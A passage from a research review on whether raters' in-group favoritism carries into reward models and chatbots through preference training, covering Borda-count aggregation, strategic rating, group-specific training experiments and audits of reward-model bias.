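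The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of endorsing responses, just large enough to keep endorsement at its starting rate. In the example, the equivalent penalty on pro-eastern answers is 0.296, which removes the whole learned gap. But if the pro-eastern answers really were better, the method would remove that advantage too.

### Pooled scores as a Borda count

If there are only two responses, the one raters choose more often gets the higher score, but with more than two, the result depends on how the training combines the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied this for any "hidden context", meaning information that affects the ratings but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's group.

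They proved that the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, a measure taken from a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the reward model fits the data best, its predicted win rate for each response, averaged over the alternatives, equals the actual average. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

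Suppose the model also writes answer C, which gives each district $500,000, and all three answers are equally good. The ranking then depends on whether raters favor insiders or penalize outsiders. With 80% eastern raters and a bonus or penalty of 0.5, the Borda counts are:

| | Raters favor insiders | Raters penalize outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A (more for the east) | 0.586 | 0.524 |
| B (more for the west) | 0.476 | 0.414 |
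| C (even split) | 0.439 | 0.561 |

The even split comes last if raters favor insiders, because nobody gives it a bonus, but first if they penalize outsiders, because nobody penalizes it. Feld and colleagues distinguish these two motives, and the raters' motive would determine which answer the training promotes, even though A beats B by the same margin in both cases.

A Borda count also gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but seriously harms the students who need the money.

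In the road example, western raters may badly need a safe road while eastern raters have only a mild preference. If the eastern b is 0.5, western raters would have to pick B 99% of the time to bring the pooled choices to 50–50. That requires a western b of about 4.6. If developers could average the raters' private scores directly, a western b of 2.0 would balance the two groups, since 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.8 × 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that weak sensitivity to intensity also has an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

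The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under further conditions, the ranking also matches the ranking by average private score. One of these conditions is that the variation among raters is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each. Group favoritism breaks this condition because raters who add a bonus to A don't add it to B.

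Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others. The ranking of the three road plans could therefore depend partly on how many versions of each plan the language model wrote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed hidden context affecting a real reward model, using a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness ratings did so 52.4% of the time. Training on both sets produced a rate of 25.1%, a compromise between the two standards that no rater had been asked to make.

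They also trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the separate sets, but 53% for the combined set. Developers could use such a drop to detect that raters disagree for some unrecorded reason, though they could not tell from it whether the reason was favoritism.

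### Why a rater might exaggerate

Under a Borda count, raters who care about the result can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60 eastern raters prefer A to C and C to B, while 40 western raters prefer C to B and B to A, and everyone answers consistently. A wins 60% of its comparisons. C wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with B, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score.

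The eastern raters can change this by pretending to prefer B to C. C's average falls to 40%, B's rises to 50%, and A stays at 60% and now comes first. The raters have lied only about the two answers they like less, so a developer looking for pro-eastern bias in the comparisons that involve A would find nothing unusual.

Numerical ratings allow a simpler kind of exaggeration. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) notes that when a system averages ratings, a person can pull the result toward their own opinion by giving an extreme score. If four raters give a response 4 out of 10 and a fifth thinks it deserves 7, an honest rating brings the average to 4.6 and a rating of 10 brings it to 5.2. Hao and Duan compare this to weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain more influence over a combined forecast. Their simulations use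 randomly generated preferences, so the results don't show how often real raters exaggerate.

In theory, a single rater can do a great deal of damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a method designed for raters with different preferences. It constructs a case in which one rater overstates a preference about a feature nobody cares about and makes the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole. This is a worst case, and the rater would need to know a lot about the other raters and the training method. Some rules for combining ratings remove the incentive to lie, but they have drawbacks. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one such rule, which decides each question by a separate vote, so overstating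 the strength of a preference achieves nothing.

Most paid raters probably lack both the information and the motive for elaborate strategies. They don't see one another's choices, and their pay doesn't depend on what the model learns. But favoring the in-group's answer every time takes no planning. If the eastern raters in the 80/20 example picked A every time instead of 62% of the time, A's share of the choices would rise from 57% to 88%, and the learned gap from 0.30 to 1.95.

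## Experiments that train models on different groups' ratings

The formulas describe what a model would learn from raters who favor their own groups. To find out what models actually learn, researchers can collect ratings of the same responses from two groups, train one copy of a model on each group's ratings, and compare the copies. The prompts, responses and starting model are identical, so apart from chance, any difference between the copies comes from differences between the two groups' ratings.

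Models trained on different groups' ratings may differ only because the groups differ in taste or strictness. To test for favoritism, researchers also have to vary who benefits from the responses.

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used an early form of the design on 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Ten online workers had scored each comment on a five-point scale from very toxic to very healthy. For each comment with raters of both sexes, the researchers drew ten scores at random from the men, from the women or from both, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They trained ten simple text classifiers on the men's averages, ten on the women's and ten on the mixed ones.

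Classifiers trained on men's labels caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of the comments that women considered toxic. For classifiers trained on women's labels, the figures were 47% and 43%. Results therefore varied more with whose labels were used for testing (four percentage points) than with whose were used for training (one point). Women agreed with one another slightly less than men did, which may be why both kinds of classifier predicted women's judgments less well.

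### What models learned from one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the design to chatbot responses. They had an open model without safety filters answer prompts about gender, sometimes with an instruction to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. They then recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs.

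For each comparison between two groups, Ali and colleagues took the same number of ratings from each group and used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models (1 to 14 billion parameters), one for each group. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rated the toxicity of the trained models' outputs from 0 to 1 and judged whether each output was emotionally aware. The table shows, in points out of 100, how the groups' ratings differed and how the resulting models differed, averaged over the seven models.

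| Quality rated | Difference between raters | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating | Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating | Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher |
| Emotional awareness | Black raters had 44% higher odds than white raters of giving a higher rating | Models trained on white raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher |

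The percentages in the middle column are differences in odds, so the differences in how often each group gave a rating are smaller. If women rated responses toxic half the time, 18% lower odds for men would mean that men did so about 45% of the time.

All three differences between the trained models were statistically significant and specific to the quality that the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

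Black and conservative raters gave the responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Leniency could explain this, because a lenient rater approves of responses that a stricter one would reject, so training on the lenient rater's ratings changes the model less.

The choice of judge could also explain why models trained on white and liberal raters' ratings scored higher. If GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness is closer to theirs, those models will score higher even if every group taught its own standard equally well. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether raters from each group would agree with it. A better test would have members of both groups rate the outputs of both models.

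People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity, where 1 would be perfect, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 among both men and women. A model trained on "women's ratings" has therefore learned from an average of quite different opinions, and another sample of women might have produced a somewhat different model.

The seven models are also a limited sample. They were small, and two did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that changing the raters can change a model's behavior, but weak evidence about how large the change would be in a leading chatbot.

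### Technical choices

Several technical decisions affected toxicity more than the choice of raters did. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement, using ratings from all the groups together:

| Training data | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
| Average rating for each response | 22.9 points |
| Majority rating | 15.8 points |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | 14.6 points |
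| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information, and that developers lose some of it when they use majority voting.

Keeping every rating may have worked better partly because it gives about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response. But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it did nearly as well. Majority voting probably did worse mainly because each response had only about three raters, who used a five-point scale. If two raters disagree, or three give three different ratings, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. This may be why majority voting was barely better than picking one rater. With twenty raters per response, it might have done considerably better.

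Requiring full agreement among raters did worst because it left too little data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 responses, so only about 260 would remain.

Other technical choices had smaller or less consistent effects, and they did not always matter more than who gave the ratings. Using the full five-point scale reduced toxicity by 4.4 points more than converting the ratings to agree or disagree, close to the 3.5-point difference between women's and men's ratings. The researchers also compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. When they trained models on both toxicity and emotional awareness at once, DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO. For emotional awareness, however, DPO led by 5.5 points, about the same as the difference between liberal and conservative ratings.

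Ali and colleagues measured only how toxic the models were overall and did not test whether majority voting moved them toward one group's standard. That omission matters for favoritism because majority voting can amplify the larger group's lean, as in the road-budget calculation.

### The comparison between women and men

All the prompts were about gender, so the comparison between women's and men's ratings comes closest to testing for a match effect. Many of the prompts were hostile to women. One was about why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid", and the response accepted the premise. Women were more likely than men to call the responses toxic and stereotyped, as one would expect if raters protect their own group.

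But the data fill only one column of the match-effect table, because they include only responses about gender. Without comparable responses on other topics, we can't tell whether the difference is specific to gender, and women could have been stricter than men about everything.

The Wikipedia study can roughly substitute for the missing column because its comments were not selected for being about gender. In that study, women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did, by 0.043 points on the five-point scale. If women are a little more lenient than men in general but stricter on comments about gender, that would be a match effect. But the comparison is very loose because the two studies used different people, texts and questions, years apart, and the Wikipedia difference was tiny.

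Ali and colleagues' analysis also doesn't separate the responses by whom they attacked. One prompt was about a man who had killed a girl, and the response described how he should be tortured. A woman who rated that response as toxic wasn't defending women. Even when a response insulted women, a female rater might have recognized a stereotype that a male rater missed, which would be in-group knowledge rather than favoritism.

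The results from the trained models have the same problem. GPT-4o-mini scored each output's toxicity without regard to its target, so the 3.5-point difference could come from fewer insults to women or from less rudeness of every kind. Researchers would have to score outputs about women and men separately to tell which. The experiment shows that models learned a difference between the groups' ratings, but not that they learned favoritism.

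### Opinions and writing style

Raters might also pass on to models traits unrelated to the responses they judge. *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs* describes an experiment that used PRISM, an international dataset of feedback on chatbots. The experimenters selected only conversations on neutral subjects, rated by people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They trained four copies of a small model with DPO, each on about 600 preference pairs from one country, and then compared the copies' answers to survey questions with those of people in each country.

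If raters' national opinions had carried over to the models, each model should have matched its own country's opinions better than those of the other three. The researchers subtracted each model's average similarity to the other countries from its similarity to its own, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The differences were 0.022 for the American model, 0.021 for the British, −0.016 for the Mexican and −0.033 for the Chilean, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

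Even the pattern of signs is probably unrelated to the raters. All four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which raises the figures for the US and UK and lowers those for Chile and Mexico. Averaging the four figures cancels this tilt and gives −0.0015.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The model had only half a billion parameters, and *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback?*, another account of the work, warns that biases from the model's original training could hide a small effect. The experiment was also less controlled than the one Ali and colleagues ran. PRISM's raters judged answers to prompts they had written themselves, so each country's model was trained on different conversations as well as different raters' judgments.

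The two models differed slightly in style. The American model used more colons and the British model used more question marks, but a classifier given 22 features of the text could tell their outputs apart only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) reports a larger change in style, based on a natural experiment. Scale AI, a company that supplies human annotation, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi measured how often each pair of adjacent words occurred in the models' outputs and compared the frequencies with samples of Nigerian and American English. Before the training that turned them into chatbots, the two models were about equally close to Nigerian English. That training moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away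 from it. Llama 2 also came to use "it is" more often than "it's", which matches the more formal style common in Nigerian writing.

This is suggestive, but Chooi only infers from Meta's likely use of Scale AI that Nigerians worked on Llama 2. Meta may also have changed other parts of its training between the two models, including the example answers that a model imitates before it learns from preferences. In addition, the Nigerian language sample is entirely written, whereas the American corpus includes transcribed speech, which has more contractions. Chooi acknowledges that differences in subject matter and setting could explain some of the result.

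Chooi also looked for "delve", a word that some people trace to Nigerian annotators. It appeared seven times in Llama 2's outputs and twelve times in Llama 3.1's. These are too few to settle anything, and the difference is the opposite of what the theory would predict. A cleaner study would start from identical models and train them on feedback from different English-speaking populations. Even then, it would test whether models pick up the raters' way of writing, not whether they learn to favor the raters' group.

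### Labels that are wrong in ways nobody notices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether developers could catch biased ratings before they affect a model, either because raters notice their own mistakes or because the reward model performs badly. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. Four times each, the page that asked for an explanation showed the response they had rejected and said they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and many explained why the rejected response was better.

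AI judges were instead vulnerable to pressure. When Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected, most corrected the mistake almost every time. But when Wu described their choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the typical model switched in 91% of cases.

Wu then randomly reversed some of the labels in a public dataset and trained two kinds of reward model on it. Reversing 16% of the labels for one kind and 33% for the other halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, fell much more slowly, by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed.

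Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it changes little when the gaps between scores shrink. Suppose 90% of raters prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. Reversing one label in ten at random lowers A's share of the recorded choices to 82% and the gap to 1.5, but A still scores higher.

The weaker scores did affect which responses were picked. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the damaged reward models to pick the best, and checked the picks with an undamaged one. When half the labels were reversed, the picks were no better than random. The damaged reward model still gave its picks steadily higher scores as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

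Random reversals are a poor model of favoritism because they have no consistent direction. One of Wu's variations is a closer model, since favoritism matters most when two answers are nearly equal. Reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when those labels were for the closest choices, but did little damage when they were for the clearest ones.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested what happens when raters' bias favors one group overall. They added a signature to each response in a large dataset, using first names that suggested a Black or white woman or man. Sixty simulated raters then voted on the responses. Two-thirds came from groups that tended to favor names suggesting a Black person, and the rest came from a group that tended to favor names suggesting a white person. When two responses differed only in the name, the response whose name suggested a Black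 person won about 67% of the votes.

A small model signed its answers with such names 52% of the time before DPO and 99% of the time afterward. A model sixteen times as large gave almost the same result. The amplification that the formulas predicted therefore also occurred in actual training, even though a minority of raters leaned the other way. Because the raters were simulated, the experiment does not measure how biased people are.

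Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on choices by 227 real raters, who tended to prefer longer answers. The small trained model was 13 percentage points more accurate at predicting these raters' later choices when the two answers differed substantially in length. This fits the earlier calculation in which the more biased reward model was more accurate, although some of the longer answers may have been better.

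### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied both whose ratings a model learns from and which group the responses benefit. Ali and colleagues varied only the raters. Ferrara and colleagues gave their raters a bias toward certain names, but the raters belonged to no social group that the names could match. Ferrara and colleagues write that they know of no public preference dataset that identifies its raters and contains responses with gender- or race-coded markers, and they call testing with such a dataset the natural next step.

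To run such an experiment with the road-budget example, researchers would write many proposals in two versions, identical except that one benefits the east and the other benefits the west. Eastern and western raters would choose between the versions of every proposal. The researchers would then train one reward model on the eastern raters' choices and another on the western raters' choices, and use both to score proposals that were not in the training data.

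In-group favoritism learned from the raters would appear as a match effect in the reward models' scores. If raters favor their own side as much as the laboratory studies suggest (b = 0.20), the eastern reward model should score pro-eastern versions about 0.20 higher than pro-western ones, and the western reward model should score them about 0.20 lower, a difference of 0.40. If both models also kept a 0.10 lean toward the east from their starting model, the two figures would become 0.30 and −0.10, but the difference would still be 0.40. Comparing the two models therefore removes any bias that both inherited from the same source.

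Some of the difference could be due to chance, since two training runs rarely give identical results. Researchers could estimate how much by comparing two reward models trained on separate halves of the eastern ratings. They could also include versions that benefit neither district, which would show whether the models had learned to favor insiders or to penalize outsiders.

To rule out in-group knowledge, researchers could repeat the experiment with raters randomly assigned to invented districts. If a match effect appeared only with real districts, the cause could be either knowledge or stronger loyalty to real places. To tell which, the researchers would need an outside measure of which proposals were better.

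Testing the raters alone would take little data. If easterners chose the pro-eastern version 55% of the time and westerners chose it 45% of the time, about 400 independent choices from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Training useful reward models would take many more choices, and the proposals would have to cover enough subjects to show whether a bias learned from road budgets also affects judgments about schools or hospitals.

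Experiments on political groups could start with existing data. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) introduces a dataset in which 7,434 people made 208,152 evaluations of AI responses, and it compares approval from liberals and conservatives. Researchers could train a separate reward model on each side's evaluations and test both models on new texts with the parties' names swapped. But the original responses don't come in swapped pairs, so a difference between the models could reflect liberals' and conservatives' beliefs about the issues as well as loyalty to their own side.

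A further version could have some raters write prompts and then judge the responses, as PRISM's raters did, while other raters from their group judge responses to the same prompts. This would test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is greater when the same person does both.

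## Audits of finished reward models and chatbots

Researchers who can't retrain a model on different groups' ratings can still test a finished one. In an audit, they give a reward model or chatbot a large set of texts and check whether its scores or answers favor some groups over others. Audits can cover systems that people use, whereas the training experiments used small models. But auditors seldom know who rated the training data.

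### Agreement with different groups of users

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, audited nine open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used PRISM, the international dataset of feedback on chatbots, whose 1,500 or so participants had reported their age, religion, location and six other attributes. For each pair of responses that a participant had scored, the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the participant's favorite higher. They then calculated:

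agreement rate of a group = comparisons on which the reward model agrees with a member / all comparisons by members

agreement disparity = highest agreement rate of any group − lowest agreement rate of any group

If a reward model agreed with 66% of Christians' choices, 62% of Muslims' and 58% of Hindus' (invented numbers), its disparity for religion would be 8 percentage points. These are some of the actual disparities, in percentage points:

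| Attribute | Smallest among the nine models | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 11.6 |

Religion has the largest gaps partly because the formula compares only the two most extreme groups, and the researchers distinguished about ten religious categories but only three genders. If every group had the same true agreement rate and equally precise data, chance alone would make the gap among ten groups about 1.8 times as large as the gap among three. Small groups increase the effect of chance, since an agreement rate based on 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 5 points. The reward model with the 16.1-point gap by religion had a gap of only 5.3 points by location, yet the statistical evidence of a difference was stronger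 for location.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps by location, ethnicity and religion may reflect where companies hire raters, and that gender gaps may be small because men and women do similar amounts of rating. This is conjecture, because they had no data on the raters. They have some evidence that preference data matter, since two reward models built on the same language model but trained on different preference data had religion gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points.

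A real gap in agreement can exist without favoritism. PRISM's participants judged answers to their own prompts, so the groups differed in their questions as well as their preferences. A reward model will also agree less often with people who choose erratically or who compare responses of nearly equal quality. And most of the responses didn't help one group at another's expense.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with public opinion. One of its datasets contains 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages with the exponential formula from the Bradley–Terry model. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three answers become 67%, 24% and 9%.

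For answers that form a scale, such as "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", Elle measured how far the model's percentages would have to move along the scale to match a group's. If a group's answers were split 30%, 40% and 30%, and the model's percentages had to move an average of 0.58 steps out of a possible 2 to match them, the alignment score would be 1 − 0.58/2 = 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match.

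Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. But the seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions (1 would be an identical order). The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and much lower for ethnic groups (0.30). The models best matched the opinions of less educated people from the American South, and were worse at matching those of certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

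The seven models may share a ranking because they learned from similar raters, but there are other possible explanations. One is that three of the seven come from the same project, OpenAssistant. Another is that weak reward models could produce a shared ranking. If a reward model barely distinguishes between the possible answers, its percentages will be nearly even, and it will best match the groups whose members are most divided. This is plausible here because, on a test of stereotypes, three of the models showed little preference even between sensible and nonsensical sentences.

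Elle also tried three ways of steering the reward models by adding text to the prompt, including a description of a group, such as "I was born as a female", and an instruction to answer as a member of the group. The three methods had effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15, where 0.1 usually counts as small, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the added text. Since these models hardly responded to being told the user's group, they probably had not learned to favor each user's own group, as suggested earlier, at least for survey questions. Elle collected most of the data between July and September 2024, and newer reward models may follow such instructions better.

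### Scores for different speakers, dialects and subjects

An auditor can instead hold the question constant and vary who seems to be answering. Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as members of different demographic groups would, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written as someone from the United States averaged −5.30, compared with −6.10 for someone from Latin America or the Caribbean. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.80 corresponds to a prediction that raters would pick the U.S. answer about 69% of the time. Answers written as a non-religious person scored higher than those written as a member of any religious group.

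The gap is larger than the 0.30 in the road-budget example, but the answers were not equal in quality. GPT-4o may write a fluent American answer and a stilted or stereotyped Latin American one, and a reward model with no regional bias would then score the American answer higher.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used translation rules to turn a standard set of prompts and responses into African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Seventeen reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better response in the translated versions, and the drop was statistically significant for twelve of them. When the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one reward model switched from favoring a refusal to favoring an answer that gave the PIN.

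All seventeen models also scored the translated responses lower than the originals. But when Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American one, and two had no clear preference. The models may therefore have been penalizing awkward machine translation. However, the human-written texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, so they were a less natural test of a reward model.

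If reward models do penalize African American Language, raters' loyalty to their own group is only one possible cause. Mire and colleagues found little of the dialect in the preference datasets, so the models had few examples to learn from. Black raters might also prefer standard English from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

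Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on public preference datasets, then added a short sentence such as "I am a woman." to the start of a response. One reward model, trained on legal advice from Reddit, scored the response with "I am a woman." higher than the identical response without it 98.8% of the time, and higher than a version with "I am a man." about 90% of the time.

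Win rates don't measure the size of the margin, but it was often large enough to change which answer the reward model scored higher. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse of two answers, while leaving the better one unchanged, lowered the model's accuracy from about 79% to 61%.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the language models before training them on preferences, and each had its own pattern. One favored "white" over "hispanic", for example, and another did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, all the models favored "woman" over "man", and mostly "black" over the other racial labels. This is the best evidence in any of these audits that a skew came from preference data rather than the original language model.

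This result still isn't evidence of in-group favoritism, because the Reddit "raters" were users who upvoted comments, and nobody recorded their gender or race. Favoritism would explain the result only if women had cast most of the influential votes. "I am a man." also beat no introduction 93% of the time, so the models seem to have learned partly that personal-sounding comments get more votes. On a different dataset of machine-written responses from Anthropic, the models preferred no introduction.

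*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models score different academic disciplines equally. The researchers took 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, such as physics and economics, and had eight reward models score each paper's abstract as a response to a request to write one. They reasoned that expert-written abstracts should be equally good in every field, so average scores should be equal. For every model, average scores differed significantly between the two fields in at least 23 of the 28 pairs.

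These differences probably have little effect on a trained chatbot, because reinforcement learning depends only on the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt. If a reward model added 5 points to every response about physics, training would still favor the same physics answers. This also weakens the conclusion by Song and colleagues that better reward models are fairer. Their measure divides the gap between fields by the average score, so adding a constant to every score would change the result without changing what a chatbot learns. For one reward model, the measure came to 263%.

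### "We are" and "They are"

Some group bias is present in models before raters influence them. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". They collected about 2,000 sentences from each model and used a separate program to label them positive, neutral or negative.

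Fifty-six of the models completed "We are" and "They are" without further instructions. Most of these were base models, which are trained only to predict text, not on instructions or ratings. Across the 56, the odds that a sentence was positive were 93% higher for "We are" than for "They are", and the odds that it was negative were 115% higher for "They are". For example, if 40% of the "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that about 56% of the "We are" sentences were positive.

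The models could have learned this pattern from their training text. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in samples of web text that developers use for training, with differences in odds of 68% and 70%.

They then trained some of the models further on Twitter (now X) posts by Republicans and Democrats. The in-group difference rose from 86% to 361%, and the out-group difference from 83% to 550%. When the researchers trained a small model on the posts with all the positive sentences about "us" and negative ones about "them" removed, both biases ended up near or below their original level. A model can therefore learn to speak well of "us" and badly of "them" from text, without anyone rating its answers.

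Preference-trained models showed less of both biases than their base models, so raters' judgments seem, if anything, to have reduced these biases. But Hu and colleagues had to give the preference-trained models a longer prompt that included a sentence from the web, which may have contributed to the difference. In the few models that could respond to both prompts, the longer prompt lowered some measures of bias and raised others.

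*Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same associations in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1 and three other models. Models assigned conservative personas expressed more hostility toward out-groups, while those assigned liberal personas expressed more warmth toward their in-group. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) finds that the biases persist in real conversations with chatbots and may be stronger there.

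However, a sentence that begins "We are" doesn't identify a group. Much of the web consists of companies and clubs describing themselves, so a model may write "We are proud to serve our customers" because such sentences usually continue that way. A preference for Nigerians or Americans is different from a general liking for "us", which raters from different countries would have no reason to disagree about.

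### The value of Nigerian and American lives

In the best-known audit of how a chatbot values people from different countries, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. They gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or another, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a utility score to each outcome so that the scores predicted the choices, much as a reward model's scores predict raters' choices. The figure of 20 is an exchange rate, the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another.

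A large exchange rate can come from a fairly weak preference. Suppose a model's utility for saving N people is 0.2 × ln(N), plus 0.6 if they are Nigerian (invented numbers). Saving one Nigerian then has the same utility as saving 20 Americans, because 0.2 × ln(20) is about 0.6. But if the choice is between one Nigerian and one American, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the model will choose the Nigerian only about 65% of the time. The exchange rate is high because the model's utility rises slowly with the number of people saved.

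GPT-4o may have learned its exchange rates from Nigerian raters who favored Nigerians. Companies have hired raters in Nigeria, and Chooi's work on Llama 2 suggests that such raters may influence a model's writing style. But no published study appears to have traced GPT-4o's exchange rates to raters' nationality. In the closest published argument, Li and colleagues suggest that reward models score Asian perspectives highly because many raters live in Asia, but they studied other models and used a different measure.

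The effect of wording counts against the conjecture. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reran the test with different prompts and found that the exchange rates depended heavily on the wording. Models may have treated "Which do you prefer?" as a question about which news would be more welcome, rather than which people they would save. News that a patient in Nigeria had recovered might seem more welcome because good treatment is harder to get there, which would not mean that the model valued Nigerian lives more. In later, similar tests, models also gave very different values to "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", which are two names for the same people. The tone of the surrounding text in the training data would vary with the name used, whereas raters' loyalty to a group should not.

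Mazeika wrote in an online discussion that letting models reason before they choose brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. Raters usually judge whole answers, so favoritism learned from them should show up in longer answers as well as in one-word choices. The shift toward 1 is therefore some evidence against raters as the source of the bias. This evidence is weaker, though, because a company may also have trained its model to say that all lives are equal. Such a model could value lives equally after reasoning but still show bias when it answers without reasoning.

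Another audit of the same family of models found a bias in the other direction. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Kerche and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make 20.3 million comparisons between places, on qualities ranging from measurable facts to matters of taste. The model consistently favored rich, Western countries. In a check against GPT-4o, the two models' answers differed by less than 3%. If Nigerian raters had taught these models to favor Nigeria in general, Nigeria should have done well in both studies.

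Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such preferences stay the same across different tasks. They gave five models the same choices, both alone and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason at some length before choosing. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. In the other, they compared 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven world regions.

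The models ranked the 50 outcomes similarly in all five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but their exchange rates between outcomes varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged over the five models. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for a small Llama model to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The value of a human life in money varied by a factor of about 1.9.

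Some of that variation is noise, since the highest of five imprecise measurements will always exceed the lowest. The factor of 2.47 also isn't directly comparable to the 20 for Nigerian lives, because Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utility scores, not as a number of lives, and they did not test GPT-4o. Still, their result suggests that a single exchange rate measured with a single prompt describes a model's values poorly.

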